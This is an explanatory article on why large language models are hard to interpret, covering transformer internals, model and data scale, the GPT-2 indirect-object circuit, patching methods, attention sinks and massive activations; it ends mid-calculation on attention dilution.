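# Why large language models are hard to interpret: long inputs, many parameters and uncontrolled training data

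## What a language model computes and what it takes to study one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the finished network uses to make predictions. Training produces those rules as billions of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what the numbers do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research, that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

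Some of the difficulty is practical. A model's input can run to hundreds of thousands of words, and a researcher has to choose which to examine. The model has billions of adjustable numbers, few of which correspond to an idea a person could name. It also learned from trillions of words that nobody selected with an experiment in mind.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design Google researchers published in 2017. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is tiny by today's standards. Suppose its input is "The dogs in the yard".

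A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units the model takes as input and produces as output. Each word in this example is one token, but a rare word would be split into several. The tokens occupy positions 1 to 5. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and stores a list of 768 numbers for each. The model looks up the list for the token at each position and adds a second list that depends only on the position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that all 12 layers read from and add to.

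Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. The block has several attention heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, and each head computes three short lists at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "yard", a head does the following:

1. It multiplies the query at "yard" with the key at each position, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score per position.
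2. It divides the scores by the square root of the length of a key and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1.
3. It averages the values at all five positions using these weights, passes the average through one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "yard".

A position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. In the example, the next word should be "are" or "were", not "is", because the subject, "dogs", is plural. But the model predicts that word at the position of "yard", a singular noun, so some head or chain of heads has to carry the information that the subject is plural from position 2 to position 5.

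The MLP block works on each position separately. In GPT-2 small, it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses them back to 768 before adding them to the stream. The 3,072 intermediate values are the neurons. As a rough division, Barez and colleagues say that attention moves information between positions, while the MLP blocks do much of the work of transforming it and recalling facts.

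In symbols, with h for the residual stream and ℓ for the number of the layer:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h′(ℓ) is the stream after the attention block of that layer has added its output. Applied to all layers in turn, the equation makes the final residual stream equal to the starting lists plus the output of every attention and MLP block. Barez and colleagues regard this additive form as central to the field, because it lets a researcher ask how much each component contributed. The equation leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which most analyses fold into the neighbouring matrices.

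After the last layer, the model compares the list of numbers at the final position with the stored list for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary to give each token a score. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. To write longer text, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats the computation for the new position.

Newer models keep this outline but alter parts of it. Xiaomi's model card *MiMo V2.5 Pro* (2026) describes an open model in which attention reaches back only 128 tokens in 60 of the 70 layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) each describe a model that replaces the plain sum of the residual stream with a learned weighting of representations from different depths. The equation above does not hold as written for these two models, so methods that depend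 on it would need adapting.

### Parameters and activations

The numbers in the stored lists for tokens and positions, and in the matrices inside the attention and MLP blocks, are the model's parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every text. GPT-2 small has about 85 million parameters in its 12 layers, 38.6 million in the token lists (50,257 × 768) and under a million in the position lists, for a total of about 124 million.

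Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text, including the residual stream, the attention weights and the neuron outputs. They change when the text changes, so a researcher who finds that a neuron is active on "dogs" needs to test many more inputs before drawing general conclusions about the neuron.

Many neurons in language models respond strongly to two or more distinct concepts and influence the model's behaviour on each of them. Barez and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. Because of them, researchers have turned to features, which are directions in the space of activations that each appear to represent one property. Under a common hypothesis called superposition, a model packs many more features into that space than it has dimensions.

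### Three kinds of experiment

The easiest way to study a model is to observe its activations. In a method called probing, a researcher records the residual stream at "yard" in thousands of sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds, the activations at that position contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural, but the model may not use that information to choose the verb.

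Input attribution, a related family of methods, scores each input token by how much the output depended on it. Barez and colleagues recommend it for triage and debugging rather than for explaining the computation. Different methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and some are insensitive to the model's parameters.

Intervention gives stronger evidence. The researcher removes or neutralises a token, an activation or a component (ablation), or replaces an activation with one from a run on another sentence (activation patching), and then observes how the output changes. If switching off one attention head raises the probability of "is" after "The dogs in the yard", that head mattered for subject-verb agreement in that sentence. Interventions are also the usual test of an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model computes. A null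 result is harder to interpret because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, which is called the hydra effect. Even a clear positive result may identify only one of several mechanisms that together produce the behaviour.

Neither kind of experiment shows which part of the training text caused the behaviour. To find out, an experimenter can change the data in one known way and train again. For example, they could delete every sentence in which a singular noun stands between a plural subject and its verb, train a second model on the rest, and compare the two models. This comes closest to an ordinary controlled experiment, and it requires at least one more training run. For an existing model, researchers more often estimate which training examples contributed to an output (training-data attribution).

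### How much there is to examine

All of these experiments are easy on GPT-2 small. K2-Horizon, a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is a good comparison because its developers disclosed far more than is usual. The figures for the largest of the six come from *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026). OpenAI reported the size of GPT-2's training set as about 40 gigabytes of web text but gave no token count, so the estimate below assumes four bytes per token.

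| | GPT-2 small (2019) | K2-Horizon 375B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 379 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 61 |
| Numbers per position in the residual stream | 768 | 6,144 |
| Longest input (context length) | 1,024 tokens | 524,288 tokens |
| Training text | roughly 10 billion tokens | about 17 trillion tokens |
| Residual-stream numbers at the longest input | 9.4 million | 196 billion |

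The last row multiplies the number of layers, the width and the context length, and it grows fastest. For a sentence of 15 tokens, GPT-2 small produces 12 × 15 × 768 = 138,240 residual-stream numbers, in 180 lists, one for each layer and position. A researcher can find every list that affects the answer by altering each in turn and rerunning the model 180 times.

Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers of width 8,192. For an input of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, its layers output about 65.5 billion numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 131 gigabytes, nearly filling the memory of one Nvidia H200 processor. The same exhaustive map would take 8 million reruns, one for each layer and token. The number of attention weights grows faster, with the square of the input length. A single head that can draw on every earlier position computes 120 weights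 for 15 tokens and about 5 billion for 100,000.

In practice, researchers take samples. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-70B, and by default kept only the middle layer's output for 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. For Llama-3.1-70B, this is still about 41 billion numbers. Long outputs are also hard to study. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods trace which components produced one specific token, and it remains difficult to summarise the computation behind a behaviour that spans many tokens.

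A large number of parameters makes a model hard to inspect and hard to load. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, January 2024) judged it infeasible for a person to inspect the units of a model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) reports a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in total and describes it as the largest open model up to that point. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, so loading them requires at least six H200s. Ergo, an Amazon model with 1.1 trillion parameters, takes up 2.22 terabytes in 16-bit precision according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, which requires sixteen H200s for the weights alone.

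These large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Most layers of K2-Horizon 375B contain 192 small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects 8 of them for each token, alongside one that processes every token. The model therefore uses about 24 billion parameters per token. This saves a lot of computation, but it does not obviously make the model easier to interpret, because the set of parameters in use differs from token to token.

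The 375B model had 450,000 steps of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Each step adjusted the parameters using about 34 million tokens, but the parameters contain no record of which documents changed them. The model then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens, which included more long documents, reasoning and computer code. Xiaomi reports pre-training MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion tokens.

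The K2 Team filtered this material, had models generate about 10 trillion tokens of it, and picked the proportions it expected to give the best benchmark scores. But a mixture chosen for benchmark scores is poorly suited to finding out what caused a model's habits. If web pages about medicine are also longer, more formal and more often in English than the rest, then a habit that a model picked up from them could come from their topic, length, formality or language. These properties are confounders because they vary together, and one training run cannot separate their effects.

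### Access to weights and training data

A researcher with enough hardware can at least attempt all of this on K2-Horizon. Outsiders cannot do so on many of the most widely used models, because the developers offer these models only through an interface that accepts and returns text. As Singh and colleagues point out, a method for such a model has to work without its weights (another word for the parameters) and without gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the network. An outsider can still experiment on the model's behaviour by varying the input and observing the output. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can record or alter activations.

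Basic facts about some models are also missing. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights. The paper reports that Qwen3-8B has 8.2 billion parameters, 36 layers and 32 query heads per layer, but notes that Google has not published Gemini's parameter count, architectural details or full training corpus. Even when companies describe their training data, the description may be of little help in tracing a behaviour to its source. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades developers on disclosure, records that Amazon trained its Nova models on licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available data. Amazon received the point for disclosing how it acquires data, but readers still cannot tell whether the training data included a given document.

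Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which makes it possible to observe the model and intervene on it, but developers usually don't release the training text. The K2 Team criticizes this practice, and its own release includes 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and code, and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the six models saved at successive points in training. For the later stages of training, however, the team provides some of the data as pipelines that others can use to regenerate it.

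Even with full access to a model, a researcher would have to retrain it to find out how one change in its pre-training data would have affected it. For the smallest K2-Horizon model, which has about a billion parameters, that would mean pre-training on 5 trillion tokens again.

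## One sentence pattern in GPT-2 small

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" far above "John" as the next word. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification, after Mary's role in the sentence. To explain how the model does it, they looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the circuit they found the most studied in the language-model literature.

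A simple rule solves the task: list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together carry out roughly this rule.

A logit is the score a model gives a token before the final softmax. The study measured success by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49% because the model gave a lot of probability to other words too. Accuracy figures for this task therefore depend on what counts as success, and on the prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for the same model.

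### Prompts from a template

The example has 14 tokens, or 15 with the marker that researchers usually put at the start of a text. Wang and colleagues generated all their prompts from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". Each template has two versions, which differ in which name comes first. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and the places and objects from 20 common words. Each of these names and words is one token long.

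This meant they could refer to the same five positions in every prompt:

- IO, the indirect object ("Mary")
- S1, the first mention of the subject ("John")
- S1+1, the token after it ("went")
- S2, the second mention of the subject
- END, the last token ("to"), where the model predicts the next word

The templates made most of the tests unnecessary. Testing every head at END takes 144 tests, while testing every head at all 15 positions would take 2,160.

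### Activation patching and path patching

Both methods need a second prompt. The authors filled the same template with three unrelated names, for example "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the rule gives no single answer. Activation patching then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the three-name prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Mary-and-John prompt and record the logit difference.
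3. Run it on the Mary-and-John prompt again, but overwrite the residual stream at one layer and one position with the saved numbers.
4. See how far the logit difference falls. A large fall means that the overwritten numbers carried information the model needed in order to favour "Mary".

Some results are predictable. The two prompts differ only at the three names, so only those positions can matter at the start of the computation. After the last layer, only END can matter, because the model makes its prediction there. The map is most informative between these points, where it shows at which layers the information moved. A complete map takes 180 patched runs.

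A researcher can also patch the output of a single head. But a head can affect the prediction directly or by changing what later heads do, and activation patching lumps these effects together. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. Suppose the question is whether head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8, counting both from zero) affects the prediction by changing the query of head 9.9 at END:

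1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the Mary-and-John prompt again, holding every head at its saved output from that prompt, except 8.6, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. Let the MLP blocks recompute as usual.
3. Record the query that 9.9 would compute in this run. It can differ from the normal query only through an effect of 8.6 that passes through no other head.
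4. Run the Mary-and-John prompt once more, overwriting only that query, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with the normal one.

The authors averaged each such measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### The 26 heads

They started at the output and worked backwards. First they looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They sorted what they found into seven classes:

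| Class | Heads | Active at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Mostly take over if the Name Movers are off |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Attend to the second "John" and turn the Name Movers away from the first |
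| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Attend to "went", the token after the first "John" |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | Copy information about "John" to "went" |

The authors also tested the supposed function of each class of heads. If the Name Movers copy the name they attend to, they should do so for any name. To check this, the authors took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP block, multiplied it by the matrices that determine what a head writes, and converted the result to logits. For all three Name Movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The Negative Name Movers passed the same test with the sign reversed, at 98%. The authors speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions and so reduce the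 penalty for confident mistakes in training.

The researchers tested heads in the early layers on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Such text has no grammar or meaning, so a head that still attends from a token to its earlier occurrence probably detects repetition in general. Duplicate Token heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three strongest heads on this measure, but head 0.10 did not stand out. The two Previous Token heads attended to the preceding token more than any other heads in the model did. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 also behaved as expected from earlier research. After a sequence A B … A, they attend to B and raise its logit. In the Mary-and-John circuit, their output mainly indicates where the first "John" is, and the researchers did not work out how.

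They found the Backup Name Movers by accident. Switching off all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name, a case of the hydra effect. They kept eight of these backup heads, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary, so the total of 26 heads depends partly on that choice.

### What the S-Inhibition heads pass on

Path patching showed that the four S-Inhibition heads change the Name Movers' queries. Patching all four made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". But this does not identify the information the heads pass on. It could be a name (avoid "John"), an absolute position (avoid position 4) or a distance (avoid the token six places before the second "John"). All three descriptions pick out the same token in every prompt from the templates, so running more prompts of the same kind would not have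 separated these confounders.

The authors therefore wrote prompts for which the descriptions imply different results. They took the output of the four heads on an altered prompt, inserted it into a run on the original prompt and measured the logit difference. The example sentences below show four of the six combinations they tried.

| Prompt that supplied the heads' output | Name | Position of first mention | Logit difference |
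|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John …, John gave" | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| "When Anna and Tom …, Tom gave" | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| "When John and Mary …, John gave" | Original | Swapped | −0.99 |
| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave" | Swapped | Swapped | −3.16 |

In the third row, the repeated name is still "John", but its first mention is now where "Mary" stands in the original prompt. If the heads passed on only the name, the model would still favour "Mary". It favoured "John" instead. All six results fit a simple formula, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

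logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Position is 1 if original and −1 if swapped. Name is 1 if original, 0 if unrelated and −1 if swapped. So the heads pass on both kinds of information, and position has more than twice the effect of name.

To distinguish absolute position from distance, the authors took the heads' output from prompts with extra words at the front, which moves both mentions of "John" by the same amount. The logit difference hardly changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, which rules out absolute position. The authors expect that most of the signal is the distance between the two mentions, but say they have no complete answer. A signal such as "the second name in the text" would also stay the same with extra words at the front, if none of them was a name.

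### How faithful the circuit is

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues applied mean ablation to every head outside it, replacing each head's output at each position with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. This removes information about particular names but keeps what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. The circuit alone had a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

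This is less impressive than it sounds. The MLP blocks stayed on throughout, and switching off all of them after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1. A smaller circuit of 13 of the same heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than all 26 did. A stricter test checked whether the circuit was complete, in which case removing some of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. It did for most sets of heads, but a search for bad cases found small sets whose removal made the circuit and the full model differ by up to 3.09, almost the size of the whole effect.

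Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and changed the test. The score fell when they replaced activations with values from one three-name prompt instead of an average, and fell again when they ablated at every position instead of leaving the named positions alone. When they cut individual connections at specific positions, which best matches the original description of the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and the middle half could span 50 percentage points. The average of 87% is therefore a poor guide to how well the circuit explains any one prompt, and it depends partly on how the test is done.

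A more basic problem appears when the prompts differ from the template. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted the words "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the prompt. Both names then occurred twice, so the circuit should have failed, because its method of crossing out repeated names would eliminate both. The full model still favoured "Mary", with a logit difference of 2.12, but the circuit's logit difference was even higher, at 2.72. With a third "Mary", the full model's logit difference fell to 1.23, while the circuit's rose to 3.17.

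The circuit outperformed the model because of its list of positions. The circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary", because no original prompt had one. The ablation therefore erased the information that "Mary" was also repeated, leaving only "John" as a name to avoid. In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the two repeated names. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer prompts, which had one extra sentence, they found all the same heads, with extra connections from the added tokens.

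### Searching without a template

For ordinary text, nobody can supply the list in advance, so a researcher has to search. A complete map for Llama-3.1-70B reading 100,000 tokens would take 8 million runs. At an optimistic one second per run, that is about 93 days for a single pair of prompts. Mapping smaller components would take even more runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model.

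Each search also needs a suitable second prompt. A researcher using a template can swap in other names, and the tokens still line up. But it may be unclear what to change in a long document, since the experiment is often meant to find out which part matters.

Attribution patching reduces the number of runs by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient. Let M be the logit difference, a an activation on the original prompt and a + δ the same activation on the second prompt. Then

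M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

where ∇M(a) is the gradient, the rate at which M changes as each number in a changes. One run on each prompt gives δ for every activation in the model, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Three passes thus replace 8 million runs.

The estimate treats the model as linear, and attention in particular is far from linear. If a head compares two positions and scores one 6 points higher than the other, the softmax gives that position a weight of 0.998. A patch that reverses the scores lowers the weight to 0.002. But the softmax is almost flat at the original scores, so the estimated drop is only 0.03, and the method would rank an important activation as negligible.

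Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives among queries and keys, and removed most of them by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Other false negatives arise when an activation's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so that a small error in either is large relative to their sum. For these, they repeat the backward pass, removing one layer's contribution each time. They recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then running real patching on the top candidates, and on random groups of the rest to estimate how much the filter missed.

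Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the network after the patched component. The largest part of the error is ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of M, which describe how the gradient changes as the patch is applied. They found this curvature to be 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neurons' own activation functions, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimate with the neurons' own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Computing the right term takes one extra backward pass per component, so they apply it only where it is large compared with the original estimate. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that divides the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

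Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, don't use the second prompt. Their method runs the model once, then works backwards from the list of numbers stored for the target token, here "Mary". At each layer, it uses a linear approximation of the attention and MLP blocks to calculate which direction in the residual stream would raise the logit of "Mary". It scores each component by how much its output points in that direction. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method took 5 seconds for a set of short factual prompts, while activation patching took 15. For questions about a paragraph of text, it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

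The method seems fast, but its rankings are approximate. On the Mary-and-John task, 14 of its top 20 heads were also in exact patching's top 20. The two methods agreed closely on the order of the heads that had a clear effect, but the rank correlation over all 1,024 heads was only 0.39, which the authors attribute to some 900 heads with negligible effects. Simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored higher than the method on the authors' combined measure of faithfulness for this task, 92.9 against 86.9. The authors also acknowledge that the method misses heads that suppress an answer, including the Negative Name Movers, and that storing the activations of a very long input still takes a lot of memory.

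### Circuits that differ by position

Even when scores for every position take little compute, researchers have to combine results from many prompts. Automatic methods for finding circuits usually add up a connection's scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this distorts the ranking of connections in two ways. A connection with a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another appears to have no effect, and a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one that is essential at a single position. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while using a different sample of prompts changed only 3.9%.

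They solve this by scoring each connection separately at each position, including the attention connections between positions. They tried it on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 41. Circuits that distinguished positions were as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections.

In these prompts, the token at each position always has the same role. For texts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues replace positions with labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, proposed the spans and labelled the prompts. It did better when given an input-attribution score, which shows which tokens mattered to the model under study. With the score, it split the starting year after the first two digits,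 as people had in their version, instead of putting all four digits into one span. On Llama-3-8B, the automatic spans gave slightly more faithful Mary-and-John circuits than the human ones, possibly because people had designed theirs around GPT-2 small.

The method still requires every text to contain the same spans in the same order. It works on more texts than a template would allow, but a researcher with one long document has no similar texts to average over. Larger models may also divide the computation differently. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads directly affecting the output did not attend to the two names. Later attempts to trace circuits in much larger models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, used features instead of heads.

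## Attention weights on the first token and on punctuation

A model computes attention weights whenever it processes a text, so using them doesn't require the second prompt and many runs that activation patching needs. A researcher who wants to know which of 100,000 tokens mattered could display the weights as a heat map over the text and look for the bright words.

In symbols, if s(i, j) is a head's score for position j when it updates position i, and v(j) is the value at j, the weights α and the head's output are:

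α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)), with k running from 1 to i

output(i) = Σⱼ α(i, j) · v(j)

Softmax makes every attention weight positive and the weights sum to 1, so a head must always attend to some tokens. Each weight multiplies a value, so a large weight on a value near zero adds almost nothing to the output. After the first layer, a position no longer represents only one word, because the value at "yard" may already contain information from "dogs".

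### Whether attention explains a prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested this mainly on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital records.

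They compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when one word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On a set of newsgroup posts, τ was only about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

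Next they changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes. A few words in these records nearly determine the correct prediction, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

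In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but objected to the substitute weights, which no trained model had produced. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, so the search for substitute weights could adjust about 179 numbers to reproduce a single output, and it started afresh for every review. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four alternative tests.

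They first trained models with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by less than 0.01, so learned attention weights contributed almost nothing there that needed explaining. They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting parameters, to measure how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot on the records of patients without diabetes.

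For the third test, they gave the BiLSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with those weights, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 with equal weights. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contained useful information about which words matter. Finally, they trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, but its weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. With the second model's weights, the simple network scored only 0.700 on IMDb, but on records of anaemia patients it did as well as with the original weights.

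Much of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as one plausible account of a prediction, but they agree that their result should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account, which includes a researcher asking which tokens a model relied on. Neither paper's main conclusions come from transformers. But Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem arose because each position in a BiLSTM can hold information from every word, and transformers also mix information across positions, in dozens of layers.

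### Attention sinks

Large transformers have a further problem, which engineers came across while trying to save memory. To avoid repeating work, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and this store grows with the text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried keeping only the most recent ones. They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. These are the figures for Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

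| Tokens kept in the store | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 newlines in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The first four words of a book cannot matter much to a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later, and the newline test shows that it hardly matters which words they are. In Llama-2-7B, from the third layer on, heads attended heavily to the first token whatever it was. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. Dropping them hurt some models more than others, and Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from about 12 to 18.

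One explanation for the large attention weights on the first token is that the softmax makes each head's weights sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for the unneeded weight because every later position can attend to it.

Attention sinks take up most of the attention in the largest models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, 2025) counted the heads in three Llama 3.1 models whose average weight on the first token, usually the start-of-text marker, was above 0.8. These heads made up 46% of all heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. They report that almost 80% of the largest model's attention goes to the first token in a typical prompt.

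Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Every attention layer averages information across positions, and after enough layers the positions could become hard to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink leaves the other positions nearly unchanged. For example, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The value at the marker is the smallest in the sentence and the value at the apostrophe is the largest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

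If this account is right, models trained on longer texts should need stronger sinks. To test this, the researchers trained small models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and common at longer lengths, while the models predicted text about equally well. This is good evidence because only the context length changed. In another experiment, the researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the effect spread further through the model without the start marker than with it. This result is harder to interpret because removing the marker can do other damage. In the researchers' small models, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56 if the marker had always come first in training.

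Leaving the first token out of an attention heat map and rescaling the remaining weights can make an inactive head look active. If a head puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token, 0.03 on a name and 0.02 on everything else, the name's weight becomes 0.60 after rescaling.

### Massive activations

The first token is also unusual in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations there are thousands of times larger than the rest. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, a middle layer outputs about 40,000 activations with a median size of 0.2. Up to four of them are massive, and the largest reached 2,622. In this model, the massive activations always occur in the same two of the 4,096 dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first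 token, while in some other models they also occur at commas and at words such as "and" and "of".

In LLaMA2-7B, these massive numbers appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. From layer 3 on, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each attention block, and at these tokens the massive numbers are so much larger than the rest that the keys and values are almost the same in every text. The attention scores of these tokens tend to be slightly positive when most others are negative, so the softmax gives them most of the weight. They therefore add nearly the same vector to the other positions each time, which acts like a constant term.

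Sun and colleagues tested this by changing the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero reduced LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, roughly the level of guessing. Setting them to their average over other texts left accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these four numbers being large, but they carry almost no information about the input. A researcher who tried only zero might wrongly conclude that they held vital information about the text.

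The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2 in which each head had its own extra key and value that did not depend on the text. It performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations. They suggest that this design could make attention maps easier to interpret, but tested it only on a small model.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, later traced massive activations to a single number in the input to one MLP block. When that number passes a certain level, the block outputs massive activations. These activations also cause practical problems. In Google's Gemma-3, they exceeded the largest value that a common 16-bit number format can hold, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). The paper also cites work linking them to difficulties with quantization, which saves memory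 by storing a model's numbers at lower precision.

### Dilution in long inputs

Without any sink, weights would still become harder to read as the input grows. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0. Since exp(5) ≈ 148.4 and exp(0) = 1, the weight of the relevant token is

- among 100 tokens: 148.4 / (148.4 + 99) ≈ 0.60
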